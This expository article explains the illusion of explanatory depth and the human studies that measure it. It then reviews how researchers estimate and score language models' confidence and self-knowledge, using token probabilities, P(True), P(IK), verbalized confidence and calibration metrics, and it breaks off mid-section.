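# Testing language models for the illusion of explanatory depth

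## What is the illusion of explanatory depth, and how is it tested in people?

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. For example, someone who has used zippers every day for decades will say they know how a zipper works. If asked to explain it in writing, step by step, they will probably start with the slider pulling the teeth together, then struggle to describe what tooth shape would hold once the slider has passed, or why the same slider joins the teeth going up and parts them coming down. Many people discover at this point that they know what a zipper looks like and what it is for, but little about how it works. When asked again how well they understand zippers, they tend to give a lower answer than before.

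Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, named the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002) and devised the test that most later work uses or adapts. The test compares people's ratings of their own understanding before and after they try to explain something, so nobody has to grade the explanation. Most research on overconfidence instead compares what people say about themselves with how they actually perform, as Körner, Schütz and Petersen point out in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024). The two methods can give different results, because a person who is badly overconfident but never notices will not change their rating.

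### The procedure, phase by phase

Participants first learn to use a scale of understanding that runs from 1 to 7. According to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they see illustrated examples of explanations of a crossbow at low (1), middling (4) and high (7) levels of understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as a vague image with almost no sense of the mechanism. Without training like this, the ratings would mean little, because one person's 5 might mean "I can use it" and another's "I could repair it".

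Next, participants rate their understanding of 48 items, including the can opener and the zipper. The number they give for an item is their self-rated understanding, and at this stage it is called the first rating. With so many items, participants have little chance to go over how each one works before rating it.

Participants then write a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, in which each step must connect causally to the next. After each explanation they rate that item again, and the drop is the first rating minus the second. The timing and layout of the second ratings may matter. Wilson notes that in the original procedure participants re-rated each item on its own, directly after explaining it, whereas Meyers and colleagues (2023) collected all the later ratings on a single page, which may have led people to compare items.

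Two further phases follow, though many later studies omit them. Participants answer a diagnostic question that requires understanding the mechanism, such as how a helicopter pilot goes from hovering to forward flight, and then rate their understanding again. Finally, they read a short expert explanation of the device and rate themselves once more. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that ratings fell strongly at each re-rating across several studies, and that participants were often shocked at their own ignorance.

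In Ylikoski's description, participants re-rate the depth of their *initial* knowledge, correcting their earlier estimate. If they were asked about their current understanding instead, their rating after the expert account should go up, because they have just read a good explanation. Several later studies leave out the expert account and simply ask people how well they understand the item. A person who has only tried to explain the item would probably answer both questions in much the same way, but anyone who adapts the procedure has to choose between them.

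Ylikoski, a philosopher of science, treats understanding as an ability. A person who understands a device can make correct inferences about it, including what would happen if some part were different. The sense of understanding is a feeling that usually, but not always, accompanies this ability. On this view, the 7-point scale measures the sense of understanding, while the diagnostic question tests the ability. A drop in the rating shows that the sense has changed, but does not by itself show how large the ability was at any point.

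In the original studies, ratings consistently fell after participants tried to explain, but the drop was modest. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that Johnson and colleagues calculated a Cohen's *d* of 0.49 from the means and standard deviations in Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, so the average rating fell by about half of the typical spread. This is a medium-sized effect by the conventions of psychology, and many individual participants could have shown no drop at all.

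### Devices compared with facts, procedures and stories

Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people's ratings fell after any attempt to produce what they claimed to know, which would suggest general overconfidence, or perhaps embarrassment, rather than a distinct illusion. They ran versions of the test on facts, such as the capitals of countries; procedures, such as how to cook pasta; and narratives, such as the plots of films. Ratings fell most for mechanisms.

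Accounts differ slightly on how much smaller the drop in ratings was for other kinds of knowledge. Wilson writes that ratings for facts, procedures and narratives fell little or not at all, and Ylikoski that people's ratings of such knowledge are quite well calibrated. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) says only that the illusion is larger for mechanisms than for recalling a film or making an international phone call, which allows for some illusion in those cases too. The cautious reading is that the other drops were small or absent. This is enough for the argument, which depends only on the difference between kinds of knowledge.

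Körner and colleagues suggest that this difference might arise because people have more practice at judging their knowledge of procedures and facts, and because they know what a complete answer looks like. Instructions for tying a tie are complete once the tie is tied, but an explanation of how a sewing machine works has no such obvious end. This is one of several competing accounts of the fall in ratings, and some of the others cast more doubt on the test.

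The contrast is also the most useful part of the design for testing another kind of subject, because a drop in self-ratings for zippers means little without the drop for capital cities to compare it with.

### Replications

Candice Mills and Keil tested children in 2004 and found that they also have the illusion about how devices work. The illusion is therefore not limited to university students, who have made up most of the samples since.

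Gaviria and Corredor applied the test to history instead of devices. Their 255 Colombian students rated their causal understanding of eight events in the country's recent past, such as the creation of the FARC-EP guerrilla movement in the 1960s, and then each explained one event, chosen at random. Ratings fell by 0.99 points on average, with a *d* of 0.66. (This *d* seems to be the mean drop divided by the spread of the drops, so it is not strictly comparable with the 0.49 above.) The drop varied widely by event. It was 1.57 points for the founding of the FARC-EP but 0.52 for the prolongation of the armed conflict, with a confidence interval that included zero. A study of only one or two topics could therefore have produced a large effect or almost none.

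In the same experiment, students who did better on a short test of reflective thinking showed smaller drops. Students who had taken university courses in Colombian history also showed smaller drops, by about half a point. Evidence on whether knowledge protects against the illusion is mixed, however. Gaviria and Corredor also cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as WiFi.

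The most informative recent replication comes from Körner and colleagues, who ran three preregistered studies with 607 people, mainly to test whether feeling powerful enlarges the illusion. In the first two studies, participants imagined being in a strong position (choosing a new flatmate, hiring for a consultancy) or a weak one (needing the room, needing the job). In the third, participants completed a questionnaire measuring their general sense of power. Power made very little difference. The drop in self-rated understanding after explaining appeared in all three studies, with a combined correlation of 0.36, which the team describes as medium to large. Five trained judges also scored each explanation on the same 7-point scale that participants used for their usual two ratings.

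| Study and condition | First rating | Second rating | Drop | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, devices, high power | 2.61 | 2.10 | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| Study 1, devices, low power | 2.53 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 2.53 |
| Study 1, procedures, high power | 4.43 | 4.22 | 0.21 | 3.88 |
| Study 1, procedures, low power | 4.24 | 4.28 | −0.04 | 4.20 |
| Study 2, devices, high power | 3.33 | 3.13 | 0.20 | 3.41 |
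| Study 2, devices, low power | 3.45 | 3.14 | 0.31 | 3.54 |
| Study 3, devices | 4.22 | 3.82 | 0.40 | 2.92 |

Study 1 again compares knowledge of devices (a zipper, a sewing machine and a tachometer) with knowledge of procedures (tying a tie, cooking pasta and driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg). Ratings fell significantly for the devices and did not change significantly for the procedures, and the difference between the two was also significant. But the contrast is less clear than the summary suggests. The low-power group's drop for devices (0.20) was almost the same as the high-power group's drop for procedures (0.21). People also gave devices much lower initial ratings than procedures, so the two kinds of item were not matched for how well people thought they knew them.

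The judges' scores are a good reason not to treat every drop in self-ratings as the discovery of an illusion. In Study 3, the judges scored the explanations at 2.92, far below the first self-rating of 4.22 and well below the second. Here people did overestimate themselves, and explaining corrected only part of the error. In Study 2, however, the judges' scores were slightly higher than the first self-ratings. Those participants had, on average, judged themselves about right at first, then lowered their ratings after writing explanations that matched their first estimate. By the judges' standard, their ratings became less accurate. The judges scored only a piece of writing, though, and a person may know more than they write down or hold themselves to a stricter standard than a judge would. Even so, an independent score of the explanation adds information that the two self-ratings cannot supply.

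In Wilson's first experiment, participants explained six devices, then re-rated their understanding of those six and of six others they had not explained. Wilson expected ratings to fall less for the unexplained devices, but they fell more. In the second experiment, participants came back after a week, and the lower ratings had partly lasted, both for devices they had explained before and for entirely new ones. Explaining one device evidently changes how people rate others, so a researcher who collects several explanations from one person cannot treat them as independent trials.

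### How a language model produces text

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses this whole procedure on a language model. In the closest experiments, a model states its confidence in an answer before and after giving it, which is different from rating its understanding of a mechanism. Some facts about how language models work are needed to see which parts of the human test would carry over.

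A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. Self-ratings are produced the same way. If a model rates its understanding of zippers as 5, the software picked the token "5" at that point. With some models, a researcher can also see the probability of each of the seven possible ratings, which human participants can't provide.

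A model's context is the text it works from, including the instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written, all of which can influence what it writes next. The network itself normally does not change during a conversation, but when the model gives a second rating, its input includes the first rating and the explanation. People also remember their first rating, and an experimenter cannot make them forget it, but can easily start a model in a new conversation that does not contain the earlier ratings and text.

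The software usually chooses each token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. The same prompt can therefore produce a 6 on one occasion and a 5 on the next. If the first rating is 6 and the second is 5, both may be draws from the same distribution, with no underlying change. Researchers can address this by repeating each rating many times, which is impractical with people because they would remember their earlier answers.

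Developers train a model in two stages. First, it learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. Then, in post-training, developers train it further on examples of good responses and on feedback that rewards some responses over others. Much of a model's manner comes from post-training, including how readily it admits ignorance, how often it hedges, and how confident it sounds when it talks about itself. A low self-rating might therefore come from a habit of modesty that the developer rewarded, and have little to do with how well the model understands zippers.

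Many current models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem before giving the final answer. This complicates the first step of the test, because a model asked to rate its understanding of a zipper may first sketch how a zipper works. The sketch is then in the context when the model gives its first rating, so that rating no longer comes before the explanation.

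## Why do people's ratings fall after they explain?

Whether to expect a language model's ratings to fall depends partly on why people's ratings fall. According to the standard account, trying and failing to explain something makes people notice the gaps in their knowledge of it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues call this the specificity principle, because it implies that failing to explain something exposes ignorance about that thing only.

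If this is right, people who write worse explanations should lower their ratings more. Wilson had research assistants count the causal links in each explanation (places where one part acts on another). In the first experiment, ratings dropped more for devices whose explanations had fewer links, and for devices where participants thought they had given a smaller share of the possible information. In the second, with 133 people, this sense of completeness still predicted the drop, but the number of links did not reliably predict it. People's impression of how they did may therefore matter more than what they wrote. However, participants judged completeness only after re-rating the devices, so lowering their ratings could also have led them to judge their explanations more harshly.

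### Explaining something unrelated

Meyers and colleagues tested the specificity principle in three preregistered online experiments. In the first, 240 participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one chosen at random, and then re-rated all six. The second experiment added a control group, who typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The researchers also told participants, before both sets of ratings, that "understanding" meant being able to state how each step causes the next, in case people had been changing their minds about what the scale measured. The third experiment replaced four of the devices with snow, earthquakes and two economic topics.

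| Experiment | Items re-rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explained device | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The five unexplained devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The explained device | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The five unexplained devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The explained item | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
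| 3 | The five unexplained items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings of the unexplained items fell at least as much as ratings of the explained one. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that an unrelated explanation works better, because the results varied a lot between items. In the third experiment, participants who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item *higher* afterwards, and their understanding of everything else lower. Neither the specificity principle nor a simple wish to please the experimenter by lowering every rating can account for this.

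The control groups' ratings also fell, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from rating the same thing twice. People may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. They also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a subjective question, a pattern known as initial elevation bias. In the third experiment, the drop for the explained item was only 0.06 points larger than the drop after copying text, so a study without a control group could easily overstate the effect of explaining. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some people probably quit when they had to explain something. The explanation group in that experiment ended up with 119 people and the control group with 145.

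*The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) also reports Wilson's finding that ratings fell more for unexplained devices than for explained ones. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people who have just failed at several explanations overgeneralize from the experience. The order of the ratings might also be responsible. Participants re-rated each explained device immediately after explaining it, but re-rated the unexplained devices at the end, after six attempts at explanation. If each failure lowers people's confidence a little further, the ratings they make last will fall most.

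In a later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers proposes that failing to explain something has two temporary effects: people recognize gaps in their knowledge of that item, and they feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade the explanations and found that participants' ratings of the item they explained dropped more when they had thought they understood it much better than they explained it. This gap did not predict how much their ratings of other items dropped. Wilson and Marsh likewise found that explanation quality did not predict the drop for unexplained devices, although with 69 participants they could have missed a moderate relationship.

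The thesis also complicates the contrast between kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell for the plots of familiar films, contrary to what Rozenblit and Keil had found, but not for common procedures. When Meyers added common procedures to the earlier experiments, ratings did not drop at all, perhaps because the procedures reminded people of how much they do know. Whether ratings drop can evidently depend on the other items in the session.

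### What does "understand" mean?

Ratings could also fall because people interpret the question differently the second time. "How well do you understand how a ballpoint pen works?" could mean "Can you use one?" or "Can you say how its parts get ink onto the paper?" Someone might accurately rate themselves 6 on the first and 3 on the second. When the experimenter asks for a step-by-step explanation, people realize that the question was about the parts.

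Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this idea without asking anyone to explain anything. In their first experiment, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. Students who saw whole devices gave an average rating of 5.37, while those who saw the same devices opened up or taken apart gave 4.22. Ratings were higher for the whole version of 40 of the 41 devices.

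Photographs of unfamiliar parts might simply have shown students what they did not know, so the second experiment used no pictures. In it, 381 students rated how well they understood the devices, and two-thirds of them also judged true-or-false statements about unrelated things. Some judged statements about what things are for, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Others judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. The average rating was 4.84 among students who judged mechanism statements, 5.10 among those who judged function statements and 5.11 among those who judged none. This fits the idea that people normally think about what a device does when they rate how well they understand it. However, the mechanism statements were also harder, so they may have lowered students' confidence in general.

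The 0.27-point difference between the mechanism and no-statement groups is about as large as many of the drops that other researchers have found after explanations. A researcher could therefore think participants had discovered their own ignorance when they had only changed how they read the question. One remedy is to make the first question clearer. Zemla and Corral report that Alter and colleagues found a smaller drop in 2010 when they asked people how well they understood how the *parts* of a pen enable it to work.

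Confusion between function and mechanism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training examples in the original procedure should have made clear that the question was about mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil also found drops for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no designed function to confuse with a mechanism. The drop was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings also fell in Meyers and colleagues' second and third experiments, which defined understanding in advance.

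### How long the drop lasts, and regression to the mean

Part of the drop in ratings remained when participants in Wilson's second experiment returned after 7 to 10 days. After another round of explaining, their ratings fell from 3.13 to 2.93 for devices they had explained before and from 3.04 to 2.70 for devices they had only rated.

Ratings of six newly introduced devices barely changed, from 2.91 to 2.82. Wilson suggests that they started low because participants' reduced confidence had spread to new devices. But everyone rated the same six new devices, including a humidifier and an air conditioner, and nobody had rated them in the first session, so they may have been harder to understand. The experiment also had no group that rated devices in both sessions without explaining any, so repeated rating may account for part of the lasting drop.

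Wilson argues that the lasting drop rules out regression to the mean, which is the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose a person rates many devices twice, and each rating is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5. Their average will be about 4 both times. But if the experimenter asks them to explain only the devices they first rated 5, their second ratings of those devices will also average about 4. Those ratings will have fallen by about a point even though the person's understanding has not changed. Ratings of devices they first rated 3 will rise by about a point for the same reason.

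If the same person rates the selected devices again a week later, the average will still be 4. Regression therefore predicts that the lower ratings will last, so Wilson's argument fails. Wilson's choice of devices is a better defense. Half the participants explained one fixed set and half explained the other, whatever ratings they had given, so accidentally high and low first ratings should roughly cancel out. Meyers and colleagues achieved the same by choosing items at random, as did Gaviria and Corredor with historical events. Random choice does not remove a general tendency to give higher ratings the first time, so a study also needs a group that rates twice without explaining.

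Regression can also create misleading correlations, even in a study that chooses its items well. An accidentally high first rating inflates both the later drop and the gap between the rating and the quality of the explanation, so the two will be correlated even if the person noticed nothing while explaining. This could account for part of the correlation in Meyers's thesis and help explain why it appeared only for explained items, since an accidentally high first rating for a zipper has no direct effect on the drop for a speedometer. Wilson's count of causal links avoids this problem because it does not use the first rating, but it predicted the drop reliably in only one of the two experiments.

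### When explaining raises confidence

In older research, explaining had the opposite effect. People who explained why something might be true, or imagined that it was, became more confident that it was true. Derek Koehler, who later worked on the experiments with unrelated explanations, reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991).

Koehler argues that when people explain why a claim might be true, they temporarily assume that it is and judge how well it would account for the evidence. For example, someone who has to explain why a certain team will win the league will think about its strengths and easy fixtures. They will probably think less about the other teams, and may become more confident in the prediction without having learned anything new.

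Something similar may happen when people defend answers they have already chosen. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people become overconfident partly because they look for evidence that supports their answer and disregard evidence against it. In earlier studies they cite, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain. In their first experiment, listing reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

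However, *Beyond the Bubble*, a study of multiple-choice testing, found insufficient evidence that students became more confident when they had to explain their reasoning.

These findings are compatible with the illusion of explanatory depth, because the tasks and the ratings are different. Someone explaining how a zipper works has to supply a mechanism and can get stuck, whereas someone arguing that an answer is right only has to find support for it, which is usually easier. People who explain then rate how well they understand something, while people who argue rate how likely a claim is to be true. Zemla and Corral describe a 2013 study in which Fernbach and colleagues compared the two tasks directly, using political policies. People who explained how a policy works lowered their ratings of how well they understood it, while people who listed reasons for it did not.

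Studies of policies also show that people can admit to understanding less without becoming less attached to their view. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, replicated the drop in rated understanding of a policy with a much larger sample than earlier studies. In a further experiment, people who tried to explain a policy before reading a persuasive argument about it changed their position less than people who only read the argument. Some of those who explained may have argued for their position while doing so, and become more committed to it.

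A language model can give either kind of explanation. If a user asks how a zipper works, the model will normally describe a mechanism. If a user asks it to explain an answer it has given to a factual question, it will usually argue for that answer, and the argument will be in its context when it states its confidence. If the human findings applied to models, describing a mechanism would lower the model's rating of its understanding, while arguing for an answer would raise its confidence in that answer. A rise in confidence after arguing for an answer would therefore not show that the model lacks the illusion of explanatory depth.

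## How can we measure whether a model knows what it knows?

Researchers usually measure how confident language models are that an answer is correct, not how well they understand something. These can differ, because someone can be certain that the back of a refrigerator gets warm without understanding why, or understand refrigeration well but be unsure which gas a particular refrigerator uses.

A model's confidence in an answer is easier to study than its rating of its own understanding, because researchers can check whether the answer is right but have no answer key for a rating of 5 out of 7. In both cases, they have to get a meaningful number from the model and then check how accurate that number is.

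### Ways to estimate a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, and its reply is called its verbalized confidence. A prompt might read, "What is the capital of Australia? Give your answer, then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be correct." A researcher can also offer a list of phrases, such as "almost certain" or "more likely than not", and assign a probability to each. Some researchers ask for the confidence in a separate prompt. For example, the template in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, then asks for a score.

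Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers can be crude. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small post-trained models, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own performance, describes a similar problem in leading models. In a study by Dai, over 75% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values, and a 0–20 scale was more informative.

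Another method uses the probability the model gives to the answer token. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth. Reply with one letter." The model might give B a probability of 0.72, A 0.18, C 0.04 and D 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. The researcher ignores the other tokens and rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the confidence in B 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this method with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions.

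The method works less well for free-form answers, because the probability is split between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and every other way of giving the same answer. Reasoning traces also make it less reliable, because if a model has already concluded in its trace that the answer is B, the probability of "B" may be close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

A researcher can also ask the model the same question 20 times, each time in a fresh context, and measure how often the answers agree. If the model answers "Canberra" 15 times and "Sydney" 5 times, its confidence in Canberra is 0.75. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that this resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

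Agreement among a model's repeated answers fails as a measure of knowledge when the model makes the same mistake every time, or when a question has many good answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the second problem for programming questions. The larger models it tested solved harder problems, but often in several different ways, so varied answers were no longer a good sign of ignorance.

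The same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed two other measures. One, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The prompt might be "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?" The researcher compares the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". This works for long answers as well as short ones, because the model always replies with a single letter.

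P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, made from the question alone, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The model must be trained to make this estimate. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many questions and marked them. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the model to predict the label. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, the output should be about 0.67.

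A high P(IK) does not always require much knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a non-prime whole number up to 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked at random.

### Scoring the estimates

Researchers score these estimates in several ways, and the same model can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A states 90% confidence in five of its answers, four of which are right, and 50% in the other five, two of which are right. Model B states 60% for every answer. Model C splits its answers into the same two groups as Model A but states 95% for one group and 85% for the other.

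Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Model A, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1, where 0 is perfect. The result depends partly on how the answers are grouped, so ECEs from different studies may not be comparable.

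The Brier score is calculated from each answer separately. The researcher counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, subtracts this from the stated confidence, squares the difference, and averages the results. Model A's four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, its one wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, and its five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.21. Lower is better, and a model that states 50% every time always scores 0.25.

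AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Model A's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

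| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| B | Always 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% or 85% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. But since its confidence never varies, it is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model C is badly overconfident, yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as Model A's.

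The Brier score reflects both qualities. It equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right. The score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21 for Model A and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model B.

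A recent experiment in mathematics produced results much like Model C's. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it solved only 9 of them (10%). Its ECE was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

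Its AUROC, however, was 0.71. The model solved 4 (24%) of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, but only 5 (7%) of the other 70. These figures are rough because they rest on nine successes. They also don't cover problems the model would have rated below 50%, which it left out.

Some of the model's forecasts were overconfident because it treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a full proof. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, though the model was predicting success rather than rating its understanding.

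### What Kadavath and colleagues found

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers were close to how often those answers were correct. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. The models were evidently better at comparing specific answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

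To test P(True), the researchers had models answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems, mathematical word problems, programming problems and questions about a missing word in a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC.

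The researchers then showed a model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who the third US president was. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is right. Seeing the list clearly improved the model's judgments on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programming and word problems. One likely reason is that a list of short answers makes it obvious how much they agree, whereas two correct programs can look different.

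Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found something loosely similar when they had people list reasons for and against each answer. In both cases, considering the alternatives improved the judgment of one answer.

P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used in training and less well on others. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
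|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

AUROC is not enough because it measures how well a model ranks problems by its chance of solving them, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked problems very well, but its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.19, compared with 0.04 after training on all four tasks.

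P(IK) also changed with information in the context. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained it only on questions without added context. On mathematical word problems, P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a solution as a hint. Misleading hints also raised it, though less than good ones did.

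P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, the researchers trained two models of the same size, which had learned from different text, to estimate P(IK). They then compared the estimates on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only Model B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.41 and 0.48. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

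### What later work has changed

Most models in use today have gone through post-training, which can distort their token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested one such model and found it badly calibrated. Flattening its probabilities by a fixed amount mostly solved the problem on three sets of questions, but they warned that more intensive training might cause problems that this adjustment could not fix.

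According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the verbalized confidence of post-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it is still too high when researchers simply ask for it. Many developers also keep token probabilities private. For both reasons, verbalized confidence has become a common measure.

Researchers disagree on which measure best separates right from wrong answers. Steyvers and Peters conclude that measures based on token probabilities consistently do this better than verbalized confidence. But *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was little better than guessing on questions about tables, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.51 and verbalized confidence scored 0.81.

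*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement among samples had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). Verbalized confidence, however, was the best guide to which answers to withhold. With so few questions, any of these differences could be due to chance.

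Combining measures looks more promising than choosing between them. For reasoning models on mathematics problems, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.81 for verbalized confidence and 0.79 for agreement when each used the largest number of samples. The two together reached 0.84 with the smallest number of samples and 0.88 with the largest, which suggests the two measures capture partly different information.

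Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Difficulty could also skew a test of rated understanding. A model might overrate its understanding if the researcher chose only obscure mechanisms, and underrate it if they chose only familiar devices.

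A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the verbalized confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and gives its actual chance of being correct as its confidence.

Liu and colleagues describe a young field without an agreed definition of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Some studies they review find a degree of self-knowledge in models, and others find almost none. Models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally weak to moderate. It tends to improve with model size, but not reliably with better reasoning, and one study found that long reasoning traces made self-assessment worse.

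One problem with AUROC, also covered in the survey, is that it partly depends on how good a model is at the task itself. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should, given their performance on the task. A value of 1 means confidence makes full use of the available information.

One study of language models found M-ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92 using verbalized confidence, and another found 0.85 to 1.05 using token probabilities, though the two tested different models. Cacioli found that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. A claim that one model has better self-knowledge than another may therefore depend on the researcher's choice of measure.

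### Asking models about effort, ability and understanding

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks from eight areas, including coding, science and reasoning about people, with a standard and a hard set. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all since superseded. In the same reply as its answer, each model rated its confidence that the answer was right and six other things, all from 1 to 10: the effort it had spent, how well it had understood the problem, its ability to solve it, how pleasant the task was, and how the task affected its goals and its self-esteem.

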